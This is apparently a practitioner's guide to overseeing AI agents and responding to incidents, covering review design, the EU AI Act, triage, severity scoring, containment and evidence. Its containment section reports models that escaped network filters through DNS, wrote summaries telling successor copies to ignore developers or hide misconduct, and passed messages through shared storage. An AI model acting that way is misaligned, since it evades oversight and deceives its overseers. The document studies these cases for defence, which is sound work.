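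Yan found much better results among people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Their decisions varied by action, and 88% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. However, participants reported feeling in control under all three permission designs Yan tested, including the one that blocked the fewest excessive actions.

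Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, gives mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (7%), while correct advice led them to fix 29 errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work.

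The claim that people simply trust machines is therefore too strong. But these studies tested advice on a judgement, and an expert weighing one recommendation is in a different position from a reviewer with hundreds of prompts to get through. Because the results vary so much, an operator has to measure how its own reviewers perform.

### Testing reviewers with planted requests

The retailer can do this by mixing known bad requests with the real ones. Suppose it plants 20 over a month. Some are for refunds after 30 days, some exceed the price paid, and some have no delivery date. The payment system blocks payment on their order numbers, even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers know the retailer runs such tests but not which requests are planted.

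The reviewers catch 14 of the 20 planted requests, or 70%. With so few requests, the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. If the retailer had set a target of 80%, it could not conclude that the reviewers missed it, or that they catch much more than half of such requests. If it plants 20 a month for ten months and the reviewers catch 140 of the 200, the rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The retailer can then conclude that the reviewers are below the target.

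Small results are even less reliable when the retailer divides them into smaller groups. If reviewers catch nine of ten planted requests in the morning and five of ten in the afternoon, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The gap may still reflect fatigue, so the retailer has reason to plant more requests in the afternoon before changing anyone's shifts.

The six missed requests are more useful immediately. If all six had blank delivery dates, the screen probably makes a blank date hard to notice. The retailer should also count how many good requests its reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 20 bad requests.

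### When output doubles and reviewers do not

The best record of what happens to review as AI output grows comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before merging them into the main code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

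| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change declined slightly.

These figures show that human review became less common and produced fewer comments, but not that the reduced review was good enough. The merge rate measures how many changes passed review, and the company had changed the review itself. The revert rate misses faults that nobody has found or that developers fixed without undoing the change. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but could not rule out some loss of quality.

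They also do not show that the remaining reviewers were careless, since a reviewer can read code closely and have nothing to add. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people missed.

The company was unusually favourable to AI, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for pull requests written with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written pull requests.

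The retailer would have a similar problem if it judged its reviewers by how many refunds it later reverses. Customers who receive money they are not owed rarely complain, so that number could stay low while the losses grow.

### More approvals, or fewer and better-chosen ones

The argument for asking people to approve more actions is that they can't stop an action they never see. In Yan's experiment, participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, compared with 53.9% when a model filtered the requests first. Participants who wrote standing rules in advance blocked about 40%. Most of them had chosen "ask me" for most kinds of action, but they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

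The argument for fewer approval prompts is that people stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it even more freedom.

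Yan's results are inconclusive because 18 actions are too few to tire reviewers. But they show a weakness in the case for fewer approvals, since reviewers can decide badly even when they are sent the right requests. The filtering model sent all seven excessive actions to participants, who still approved 46% of them.

The choice depends on how well the operator can pick out the bad requests. Suppose 12 of the retailer's 1,200 daily requests are bad, and reviewers catch 30% of them when they spend 36 seconds on each request and 70% when they spend three minutes.

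| Approach | Bad requests caught per day |
|---|---|
| Skim all 1,200 | 3.6 |
| Review 240 carefully, chosen at random | 1.7 |
| Review 240 carefully, chosen so that they include 10 of the 12 | 7 |

On these assumptions, a selection must include at least six of the 12 bad requests for the retailer to do better by reviewing it carefully than by skimming everything.

Simple rules can improve the selection of actions for human review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by reversibility and impact, then blocking dangerous ones, automatically approving low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person. The retailer could block any refund without a delivery date, automatically pay refunds under $50 with complete records, and send the rest to staff. Mondaq suggests human approval for actions that affect consumers or sensitive data, put a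 significant sum at risk or would be hard to reverse. Those criteria would cover most refunds, so the retailer still needs to set an amount below which it accepts the risk.

Most operators with many requests are better off requiring human approval for fewer of them, provided that they check what the rules let through. For example, staff could read a random sample of 20 automatically approved refunds a day and tighten the rules if they find bad ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

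### Blaming the reviewer or the design

The operator may share the blame for a bad approval. If it gives a supervisor 36 seconds and no delivery date, it has already made a mistake likely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability". *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

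The effort of refusing also affects oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. If the retailer's supervisor can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, the supervisor will approve more often.

Reviewers with the same tools still differ in how many faults they fix. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. This suggests that feedback helps, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

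Planted requests can help show whether the problem lies with the screen or the reviewer. If four of five reviewers miss the same blank date, the retailer should fix the screen. If only one reviewer repeatedly misses it, the retailer should talk to that reviewer and offer training. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible if they had the facts, time, training and authority, and their colleagues usually catch the same fault. Otherwise the responsibility lies with whoever designed the screen or set the workload. Punishing the reviewer in those cases would teach others to hide their mistakes.

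### What Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require

The EU AI Act places its oversight duties on the companies that build and use high-risk AI systems, not on individual reviewers. Article 14 concerns design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

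- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and retain the logs they control for at least six months.

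Together, the two articles cover the information, understanding and authority that human overseers need, and a working way to stop the system. Neither sets a minimum time for a review. A regulator might treat time as part of the "necessary support", but the text does not settle this.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems embedded in products or serving as their safety components, the date is 2 August 2028, the law firm VdA reports.

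The refund agent is probably not high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses that the rules cover. If the retailer used an agent to shortlist job applicants in the EU, the retailer would probably have to comply with Article 26 from December 2027, and the agent's supplier would have to comply with Article 14.

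## Triage: deciding what happened, how severe it is and who acts

At 2:10 a.m. on a Sunday, an alert tells the retailer's on-call security engineer that the refund agent has changed the bank details on three customers' accounts, which is not part of its task. The cause could be an attacker, a faulty tool or the model itself. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, but the engineer has to act within minutes. In triage, responders make the first decisions: whether the event is an incident, what kind it is, how severe it is and who handles it.

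### Seven questions in order

The engineer can work through seven questions, with the most urgent first so that she can limit the damage before she fully understands what happened.

1. Is the agent still acting? She checks the logs of the customer database and the payment system, which the agent can't edit. The last change was at 2:07, and two more accounts are in the queue.
2. Can someone pause it safely? The plan should answer this in advance for every agent. The refund agent can stop between two refunds, but stopping halfway through one could leave a payment missing from the ledger. She holds the queue and pauses the agent at 2:14.
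3. What has it touched? She lists the accounts, payments, messages and other agents that it has affected. One $250 refund has already gone to a changed bank account.
4. Which categories may apply? She writes down every plausible one and marks it as provisional. This is unauthorised behaviour, and probably overly permissive access too, since a refund agent should not be able to edit bank details.
5. How severe is it? She uses the retailer's written scale and assumes the worse of two plausible answers.
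6. Who owns it? She names one person to lead the response. Until someone else accepts the job, she is that person.
7. When will someone review the verdict? She sets a review for 3:10, or earlier if she learns something important.

Revision 3 of NIST's guide splits this work into two reviews. A quick one confirms that an incident has occurred and estimates its severity and urgency, and a more detailed one sorts it by type. NIST also advises teams to apply their incident criteria to assumed facts as well as known ones. The engineer can therefore declare an incident on the assumption that the new bank details are wrong, without waiting to check with three customers who are asleep.

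The third question is harder for agents than for ordinary software. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that an agent can reach many connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. The agent that made the changes may also have been acting on another agent's request, and SC Media warns that teams which don't trace these requests may restrict the wrong account. If a billing agent asked for the new bank details, pausing only the refund agent would leave the billing agent able to ask another agent. SC Media suggests testing whether the operator can, within two minutes, trace any credential in use from the person who authorised the work to the agent doing it.

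Answering the fourth question depends on suitable categories. Microsoft's security blog warns that if a plan has no category for a type of harm, responders will file the event under "other" and lose useful information.

People outside the organisation will be the first to report some incidents. NIST gives the example of someone who says that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs, and advises taking such reports seriously. The retailer therefore needs a public address for these reports and someone to check it every day, including weekends.

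Teams often skip the last question. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June. With a scheduled review, they would have reconsidered that decision while the test was still running.

### Pausing the agent before classifying the event

Published procedures differ on whether to classify an incident before containing the agent. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of a software toolkit for governing agents, allows 15 minutes for triage, during which the team picks a severity and a category and appoints a commander. The team contains the agent only after that. The *Agent Behavioral Incident Response Playbook*, written for financial firms that use Microsoft's Copilot, lists disabling the agent as the first action in all four of its incident categories.

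The retailer can compare the cost of pausing the agent immediately with the cost of classifying the event first. If the refund agent is paying a wrong $250 refund every two minutes, letting it run during a 15-minute classification could cost $2,000. The agent normally sends about 28 messages an hour, so a 15-minute pause delays about seven. If each delay costs $5 in goodwill, the total is $35. On these figures, pausing first is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than about a 2% chance of being right.

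Stopping an agent can be more disruptive than this. Saul says that killing one can corrupt the systems that rely on it, and that containment sometimes does more damage than the attacker. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) adds that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down much more than it needs to. There can also be a reason to keep watching an attacker. NIST notes that this helps the investigation but delays the return to normal work.

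These are good reasons to prepare a safe pause in advance, but weak reasons to leave a harmful agent running while people discuss how to classify the incident. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes live, covering what to do with the system while the cause is unknown. If the plan lists no safe way to pause the whole agent, the engineer can revoke its access to the tool it is misusing.

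Written procedures also need to be consistent. In one part of Microsoft's workflow, teams are supposed to use the kill switch for both of the two highest severity levels. In another part, the kill switch is only for the highest level, and for the second, teams are supposed to disable a rule or tool, or make the agent read-only. An engineer handling a second-level incident would have to guess which instruction to follow. Whichever instruction is right, a plan needs another way to stop the agent, because one of the workflow's examples of a second-level incident is a kill switch that has failed.

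People may respond too slowly even with a good procedure. According to National Law Review, the three US agencies recommend that, for training and testing, affected runs be shut down automatically and similar agents paused. An operator that wants automatic pauses needs to know how many of its alerts are real.

### Nine real alerts among 509

Suppose the retailer's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, and 10 of these are truly out of scope. A company could reach that volume with fairly modest use. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* repeats figures from the security company BeyondTrust, in which coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, or roughly 46,000 a day. People had made about 132,000 requests, so each led to nearly ten commands on average.

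An automatic monitor catches 90% of the retailer's out-of-scope calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones. Each day, it catches nine of the ten out-of-scope calls but also flags about 500 of the 99,990 good ones. Of the 509 alerts, 1.8% are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 42 hours a day. If every alert paused an agent, there would be a pause roughly every three minutes, and the chance that each pause was justified would be barely high enough to break even in the refund example.

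A second check can examine the flagged calls. Suppose it clears 98% of the false alarms and keeps all the real ones:

| | Real alerts | False alarms | Share that are real | Time to check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 42 hours |
| Both checks | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

The second check looks at 509 calls instead of 100,000, so it can be slower and more expensive. Ordinary code can check a refund by comparing the amount, date and customer with the order record. Another AI model can check calls that are harder to judge by reading them alongside the agent's authority record. That model should come from a different family, because closely related models may make the same mistakes. National Law Review reports that the agencies give similar advice for verifying facts in an investigation.

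The retailer could hold each flagged call until the second check finishes, and pause the agent only if that check also flags it. This would produce about 19 pauses a day, around 10 of them unnecessary. If each unnecessary pause lasts 15 minutes, the retailer would lose about two and a half hours of work a day across all its agents.

These results hold only if the second check never clears a real alert. If it wrongly clears one of the nine, the retailer catches only eight of the ten bad calls. Neither check recovers the call that the monitor missed. Reading 200 unflagged calls at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it, so the retailer has to rely on other evidence, such as customer complaints and a nightly comparison of payments with orders.

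The retailer could instead make the first monitor stricter about what it flags. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but also reduced detection to 70%, there would be seven real alerts among 107, and three bad calls would get through. SC Media describes the same trade-off: narrow rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones wear out the people who read the alerts. Its own sample rule raises an alert if any of four things happens:

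- the agent's credential comes from an unexpected place;
- the agent calls a tool outside its task;
- its output is more than three standard deviations above its usual volume;
- it makes more calls to other systems than its limit allows.

SC Media also advises sending these alerts to the security team's existing console, because nobody will watch a second one.

The share of real alerts also falls if out-of-scope calls are rarer. If there were only one such call a day, about one in 12 alerts from both checks together would be real. The retailer should therefore count how many of its own alerts are real before it lets them pause anything automatically.

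### What the published severity schemes measure

Once an alert looks real, the team has to decide how quickly to respond. Microsoft's workflow has four levels, each with a deadline. So does *Control 3.4* (2026), a set of incident procedures for financial firms, but its deadlines are much shorter:

| Microsoft's level | What it covers | Microsoft's deadline | *Control 3.4* deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
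| P0, critical | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| P1, high | The agent has got around a policy and could cause harm | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| P2, medium | The agent is behaving oddly, with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | 4 hours |
| P3, low | Somebody has set a control wrongly, with no effect on users | 1 week | 24 hours |

Microsoft's levels mainly measure whether harm has occurred. They are quick to apply, which matters at night, but they take little account of scale. Microsoft lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example of P0 and sets no minimum amount, so one mistaken $250 refund gets the same level as a leak of two million people's data. The levels also ignore whether anyone can undo the harm. An unused token that could expose those two million people's data fits P3 best, which gives the retailer a week to remove it.

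The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells teams to consider severity, how far the damage could spread, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers or patients. This covers more than Microsoft's levels, but each playbook has to set its own severity criteria. A sample playbook for poisoned training data assigns a severity of 75 and an impact of 60, but doesn't explain them in a way that would help the retailer score its own refunds. The scores are also set for the whole playbook, so a small incident and a large one would start with the same scores.

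The Coalition's first triage step is to confirm that the event is a security incident, so a team could dismiss the 40 coffee machine refunds at that point. The framework's summary also divides incidents into four types, including performance failures and bias, while its main text uses five, including data, model and infrastructure incidents. Two responders who read different parts could easily label the same event differently.

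SC Media's eight-stage programme is mostly about evidence. Its first four stages are to detect the event, identify the agent and whoever delegated the work, reconstruct the agent's actions, and assess the impact. The impact assessment includes checking whether each action is reversible and whether it set off further changes. For example, a new bank account number might also reach the retailer's payroll or tax systems. These four stages suit the detailed second review better than the first few minutes, because they contain no severity levels or deadlines and put reconstruction before impact. Reconstruction could take a long time because, as SC Media notes, an agent can make hundreds of calls within seconds.

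No one appears to have published a test of whether responders using any of these three schemes agree with one another or reach correct verdicts. Microsoft's deadlines and the Coalition's criteria are therefore best treated as suggestions from experienced practitioners. Microsoft acknowledges in its blog that a severity scale can guide judgement but not replace it, since wrong medical information is more dangerous than wrong trivia.

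### Scoring three events on six factors

NIST lists factors that operators could use to build their own severity scale, including the importance of the affected system, the effect on data, the type of attacker and how easily the organisation can recover. The type of attacker is less useful for agent incidents, which may not involve one. It makes sense to add loss of oversight as a factor for agents. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies list monitor outages and tampering among the events that need a shutdown policy, even though neither necessarily causes damage.

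The retailer could score six factors from 0 to 4, using 1 and 3 for cases in between:

| Factor | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | None confirmed | A loss the business can absorb | Serious injury, or a loss that threatens the business |
| Credible further harm | None | More losses of an ordinary size | Serious harm to a very large number of people |
| Reversibility of what has happened | Nothing to undo | Undoing it needs outsiders' help | Nobody can undo it |
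| Spread to outsiders | None | Dozens of people | Thousands of people, or another organisation's systems |
| Continuing activity | The agent has stopped | It is running and the fault could recur | It is causing harm now |
| Loss of oversight | Every check worked | No check covered the action | Nobody can see or stop what the agent is doing |

Suppose three events reach the team on the same Monday. The refund agent has paid $10,000 in wrong refunds, which the retailer can probably recover. An engineer has found an unused token that gives another agent access to two million customer records. The approval step failed over the weekend, so 1,200 requests went through without anyone reading them. The step is working again, but nobody has checked those requests yet.

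The scores below are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

| Factor | Wrong refunds | Unused token | Unreviewed approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Credible further harm | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spread to outsiders | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Continuing activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of oversight | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Highest factor | 2 | 4 | 3 |

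Ranking the incidents by the sum of their factor scores puts the refunds first, then the approvals, then the token. Ranking them by their highest single factor reverses that order. Microsoft's levels give the same order as the sum, with the refunds at P0, the approvals at P1 or P2 depending on whether the failure counts as getting around a policy, and the token at P3.

Adding up the scores favours events that are moderately bad in several ways, and it can count the same thing twice. The refunds, for example, score for both harm and outsiders because of the same 40 payments. The sum also treats a point of lost oversight as equal to a point of harm, though nobody has shown that they are equal. Ranking events by their highest score instead favours those that are severe in a single way. An event that scores 3 on all six factors would rank below one that scores 4 on one factor and 0 on the other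 five.

The highest factor score is a safer guide than the sum to how soon someone must act, because low scores on other factors do not make a leak of two million records less serious. The sum can then rank events with the same highest score. The retailer could also raise the urgency of any event with a sum of 12 or more, to catch events that are bad in many ways.

A task's urgency doesn't depend on how much work it takes. Revoking the token might take ten minutes once someone has confirmed that nothing depends on it, while a careful review of the 1,200 approvals takes 60 hours. The team should deal with the token first, then start on the approvals and the refunds in parallel.

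The scores will change as the team learns more. The approvals score 0 for harm only because nobody has checked them. If staff find a dozen bad payments among them, their harm score might rise to 2, which would make their total equal to that of the refunds. After the engineer revokes the token, its score for further harm drops to 0, unless the logs show that somebody used it. The team should record the reason for each score so that reviewers can see what has changed.

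### Who may decide what

A severity score is little use if nobody knows who may act on it. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, suggests asking staff who can make the "no-go" decision to stop operations, and the law firm Bristows tells in-house lawyers to settle who may suspend an agent during an incident. The retailer could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | If they can't be reached |
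|---|---|---|
| Pause an ordinary agent for up to four hours | Anyone on duty | Does not arise |
| Declare an incident and set the first severity | Security engineer on call | The deputy on call does it |
| Lower the severity | Security, after hearing from the agent's owner | The severity stays as it is |
| Decide whether personal data is involved | Privacy lead | The team assumes that it is |
| Decide whether a legal deadline has started | Legal | The team assumes that it has, and records the time |
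| Keep a suspect agent running | Senior manager, in writing | The agent stays paused |
| Restart the agent | Its owner, once security agrees | The agent stays paused |

Any junior employee can immediately make a cautious choice, such as pausing the agent, but riskier choices need someone more senior. Legal and privacy staff do not have to approve a pause. They decide questions that need their expertise, which can usually wait an hour.

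The Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of responsibilities is less suitable for a night shift. It puts the incident commander in charge of taking a model offline and has an AI engineer do the work, but it also lists the legal team as people to consult, so the model may keep running if they can't be reached overnight. The table also has no column for the agent's owner or for privacy staff, though it is only an example for organisations to adapt.

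In a second table, the Coalition makes product managers accountable for how their organisation defines severity, although security staff do the work. A product manager knows what an outage costs, but a manager responsible for an agent's sales also has a reason to rate its faults as minor. The retailer can avoid this conflict by letting security set the first rating and the agent's owner challenge it at the review.

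The hardest case is an agent that brings in revenue overnight. Suppose a sales agent takes orders worth $3,000 an hour, and at 2:14 a.m. it starts offering unapproved discounts. Saul recommends deciding in advance what each containment option would cost the business and who may accept that cost. The retailer could let the security engineer pause the agent for one hour without approval, which puts at most $3,000 of orders at risk. During that hour, she phones the duty manager and then two deputies, and if none of them answers, the agent stays paused.

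If nobody answers until 8 a.m., the pause could cost about $17,000 in orders. The retailer could reduce this loss by preparing a simple order form for shoppers to use while the agent is off. If the form keeps 80% of the sales, the same pause costs about $3,500. The retailer could also pay managers to be on call. Both measures have to be in place before the incident, and they make it easier for the engineer to stop the agent without worrying about her job.

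An attacker who knows the rule could set off false alarms to shut down the retailer's sales. After two mistaken pauses in one night, the retailer could require a second person to agree to any further pause. It should not remove the engineer's authority altogether, because the same attacker might also be giving out the discounts.

The plan should also specify when to involve more people. NIST uses "escalation" for adding staff or time to a response, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. A team reading 1,200 approvals needs more staff, but may not need higher management. Under *Control 3.4*, a critical incident goes to the heads of security and compliance within 15 minutes. The system also escalates overdue cases automatically, so escalation doesn't depend on staff admitting that they are behind.

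*Control 3.4* also requires staff to fill in a root cause before they close an incident, although an agent's failure may have no single cause. If the form does not accept "unknown", staff will either leave incidents open indefinitely or invent a cause.

### Testing the scheme with two teams

A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident without touching real systems, can test whether the retailer's scale gives consistent answers. Two teams in separate rooms get the same 20 short descriptions of events and have an hour to assess them, which allows three minutes for each. For every event, they write down whether to pause the agent, which categories may apply, how severe it is on a four-level scale, and who decides. Each team should include someone from security, an agent's owner, a lawyer and an engineer who understands the model.

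Suppose the teams choose the same severity for 13 of the 20 events, or 65%. If each team used all four levels equally often and chose at random, they would still agree on about five. The teams therefore agreed on eight more events than expected by chance, out of a possible 15 more, which gives a score of 53% on a measure called Cohen's kappa. With only 20 events, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the retailer shouldn't read much into a small change between exercises.

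The retailer can learn more from the seven disagreements than from the percentage. If one team rates the unused token as critical and the other as low, the second team may have scored only the harm already done. The retailer can add the token to the scale as a worked example. If the teams agree that the sales agent is dangerous but name different people as authorised to stop it, the table of decisions needs to be clearer. A second exercise can show whether the changes worked if it uses new events, since the teams might remember the answers to the old ones.

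Two teams can also agree and both be wrong, so some of the descriptions should come from real incidents, with the outcome removed. For example, the teams could receive only what OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June. If both teams let the test continue, they have agreed on the wrong decision. The exercise should also include warning signs that turned out to be harmless, or the teams will learn to stop everything.

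Organisations differ on how often to run exercises. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time. Microsoft's online documentation recommends at least one exercise a year with AI scenarios, such as an incident with an unclear cause or a flood of harmful outputs. Quarterly exercises make more sense for an operator whose agents change often, because a new tool can make a previously safe way of pausing an agent unsafe.

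An exercise doesn't need an attacker. In one of the 60-minute role-plays that Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while the tool is assessing a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The participants have to decide what to do with the tool before anyone can repair it.

An organisation that rehearses one incident at a time may not notice that it has too few people to handle several. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations whether they have rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week. The retailer could rehearse the changed bank details and the unauthorised discounts together, and might find that both plans rely on the same engineer. It should also phone its duty managers one night without warning to find out who answers.

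## Containment, evidence and return to service

Containment means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading before anyone repairs its cause. When the engineer pauses the refund agent at 2:14 a.m. on Sunday, it has already changed three customers' bank details and has two more changes queued. Pausing the whole agent is one of several containment methods, and each interrupts different work.

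### Six ways to stop an agent, from narrowest to widest

| Step | What keeps running | What breaks | How to confirm that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Refunds and replies | Genuine changes of bank details wait for staff | Try a harmless test change with the agent's key. The database should refuse it |
| Remove a tool | Refunds and replies | Everything else the tool did, such as correcting addresses | Call the tool's system directly with the agent's key |
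| Revoke credentials | Staff and programs with their own keys | Every program that shares the revoked key | Try the old key, and any open session, on each system it could reach |
| Pause the agent | The shop and the other agents | All of the agent's refunds and replies | Look for new entries from the agent in the payment and customer systems |
| Pause similar agents | Agents with nothing in common with this one | Work in several departments | Compare the list of paused agents with those actually running |
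| Cut the network | Programs that need no outside connection | Payments, email and perhaps remote logging | Try several routes out from the agent's machine |

A block has to be in the system that the agent acts on, not in the agent's instructions. Removing a database tool from the agent's scaffolding may not be enough either, because an agent that can run code may still call the database directly.

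Engineers have to end an agent's open sessions as well as revoke its key, because many systems exchange a long-lived key for a temporary session that can stay open for an hour or more after the key stops working. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said more attention is needed to "authorization-scoped containment", which means withdrawing an agent's permissions across all its connected services instead of isolating one machine. This depends on an accurate register of credentials.

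Similar agents are those that share the suspect agent's model version, instructions, tools, keys or storage. Responders can easily overlook shared storage, which OpenAI's agents used to pass messages in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Cutting off an agent's network access has to cover every route. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the network filters in its training environment and reached a public chatbot by sending queries through the internal DNS resolver, the service that looks up internet addresses. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic kill switch failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

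The retailer's engineer should therefore look for new activity a minute or two after every stop command, and take the next wider step if she finds any. Wider steps have their own risks. Saul warns that rolling back a model can break services that depend on it, and that isolating a vector store (a database an AI system searches for relevant text) can take production systems offline. He also advises teams to work out in advance how much damage doing nothing would cause.

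On Sunday the engineer doesn't know what else the agent has done, so a full pause is reasonable. A pause until 8 a.m. would delay about 160 messages. If she finds from the logs before then that the agent misused only one tool, she can replace the pause with a block on that tool and let refunds resume.

### Queued jobs, delegated work and half-finished payments

Work that the agent has already handed to other systems can continue after a pause. The engineer might find four such jobs:

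- Two changes of bank details are in the queue. She holds them and does not delete them, because they are evidence.
- The agent had requested a $90 refund and received no reply. She looks up the order number in the payment system before anyone retries it, since the customer might otherwise receive $180.
- The agent had asked the billing agent to update three invoices. The billing agent has its own key and is still working, so she cancels the request there.
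- A scheduler will retry failed changes at 6 a.m. She has to cancel this job separately.

An agent's saved notes can also carry a fault past a restart. On long tasks, agents write summaries so that a fresh copy can continue the work. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had added instructions unrelated to its task. In one, the model told the next copy to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI called this behaviour extremely rare. It found a related problem more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, which told the next copy in some summaries to hide mistakes or misconduct. OpenAI's monitors detected such behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during that model's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

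The retailer should keep the refund agent's old notes as evidence but not give them to the restarted agent. Staff can rebuild the list of unfinished refunds from the order system.

### Evidence to save before it changes

| Evidence | In Sunday's case | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and context | The standing instructions, customers' emails and earlier tool results | The scaffolding discards the context on restart |
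| Model and configuration version | The version name, settings and tool descriptions | The supplier or an engineer updates them |
| Tool calls and refusals | All five attempted changes, and each system's response | Some logs keep only successful calls |
| Permissions in force | What the agent's key allowed at 2:07 | The engineer revokes the key |
| Approvals | Who gave the agent a tool that edits accounts | The settings page shows only the current state |
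| Outputs and recipients | Any messages to the three customers | Staff delete or correct them |
| Logs of the systems acted on | Entries in the customer database and payment system | The logs expire, or the agent can edit them |

Containment can destroy some of this evidence. Pausing the agent usually leaves its context in memory, but ending the process erases it. If the agent is still causing harm, the engineer pauses it first, then copies the context and the list of permissions before she revokes anything. Cutting a machine's network connection may stop it from sending its logs to central storage, so she should note the time.

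She can have a program calculate a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. If she stores the hashes where the agent can't reach them, investigators can later check that nobody has altered the copies. She should also record the difference between the systems' clocks. If the payment system's clock runs 40 seconds fast, a payment made just before a bank change will seem to come after it.

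The operator also needs logs from its identity system, which records the accounts and tokens that agents use. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar points out that the US agencies' October practices recommend monitoring models, scaffolding, machines and networks, but not identity systems. This omission matters most for companies that buy an agent from a supplier, because the supplier holds the agent's own records.

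### What agent incident reports need

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova et al., September 2026) gathers the views of 23 experts on what reports about compromised agents should contain. Such a report has to describe the whole sequence of steps that led to the harm, known as the trajectory.

Much of their list records both what the design allowed and what actually happened. The retailer's report might include these entries:

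| Element | By design | On Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | May pay refunds up to $300 without approval | Changed bank details without approval |
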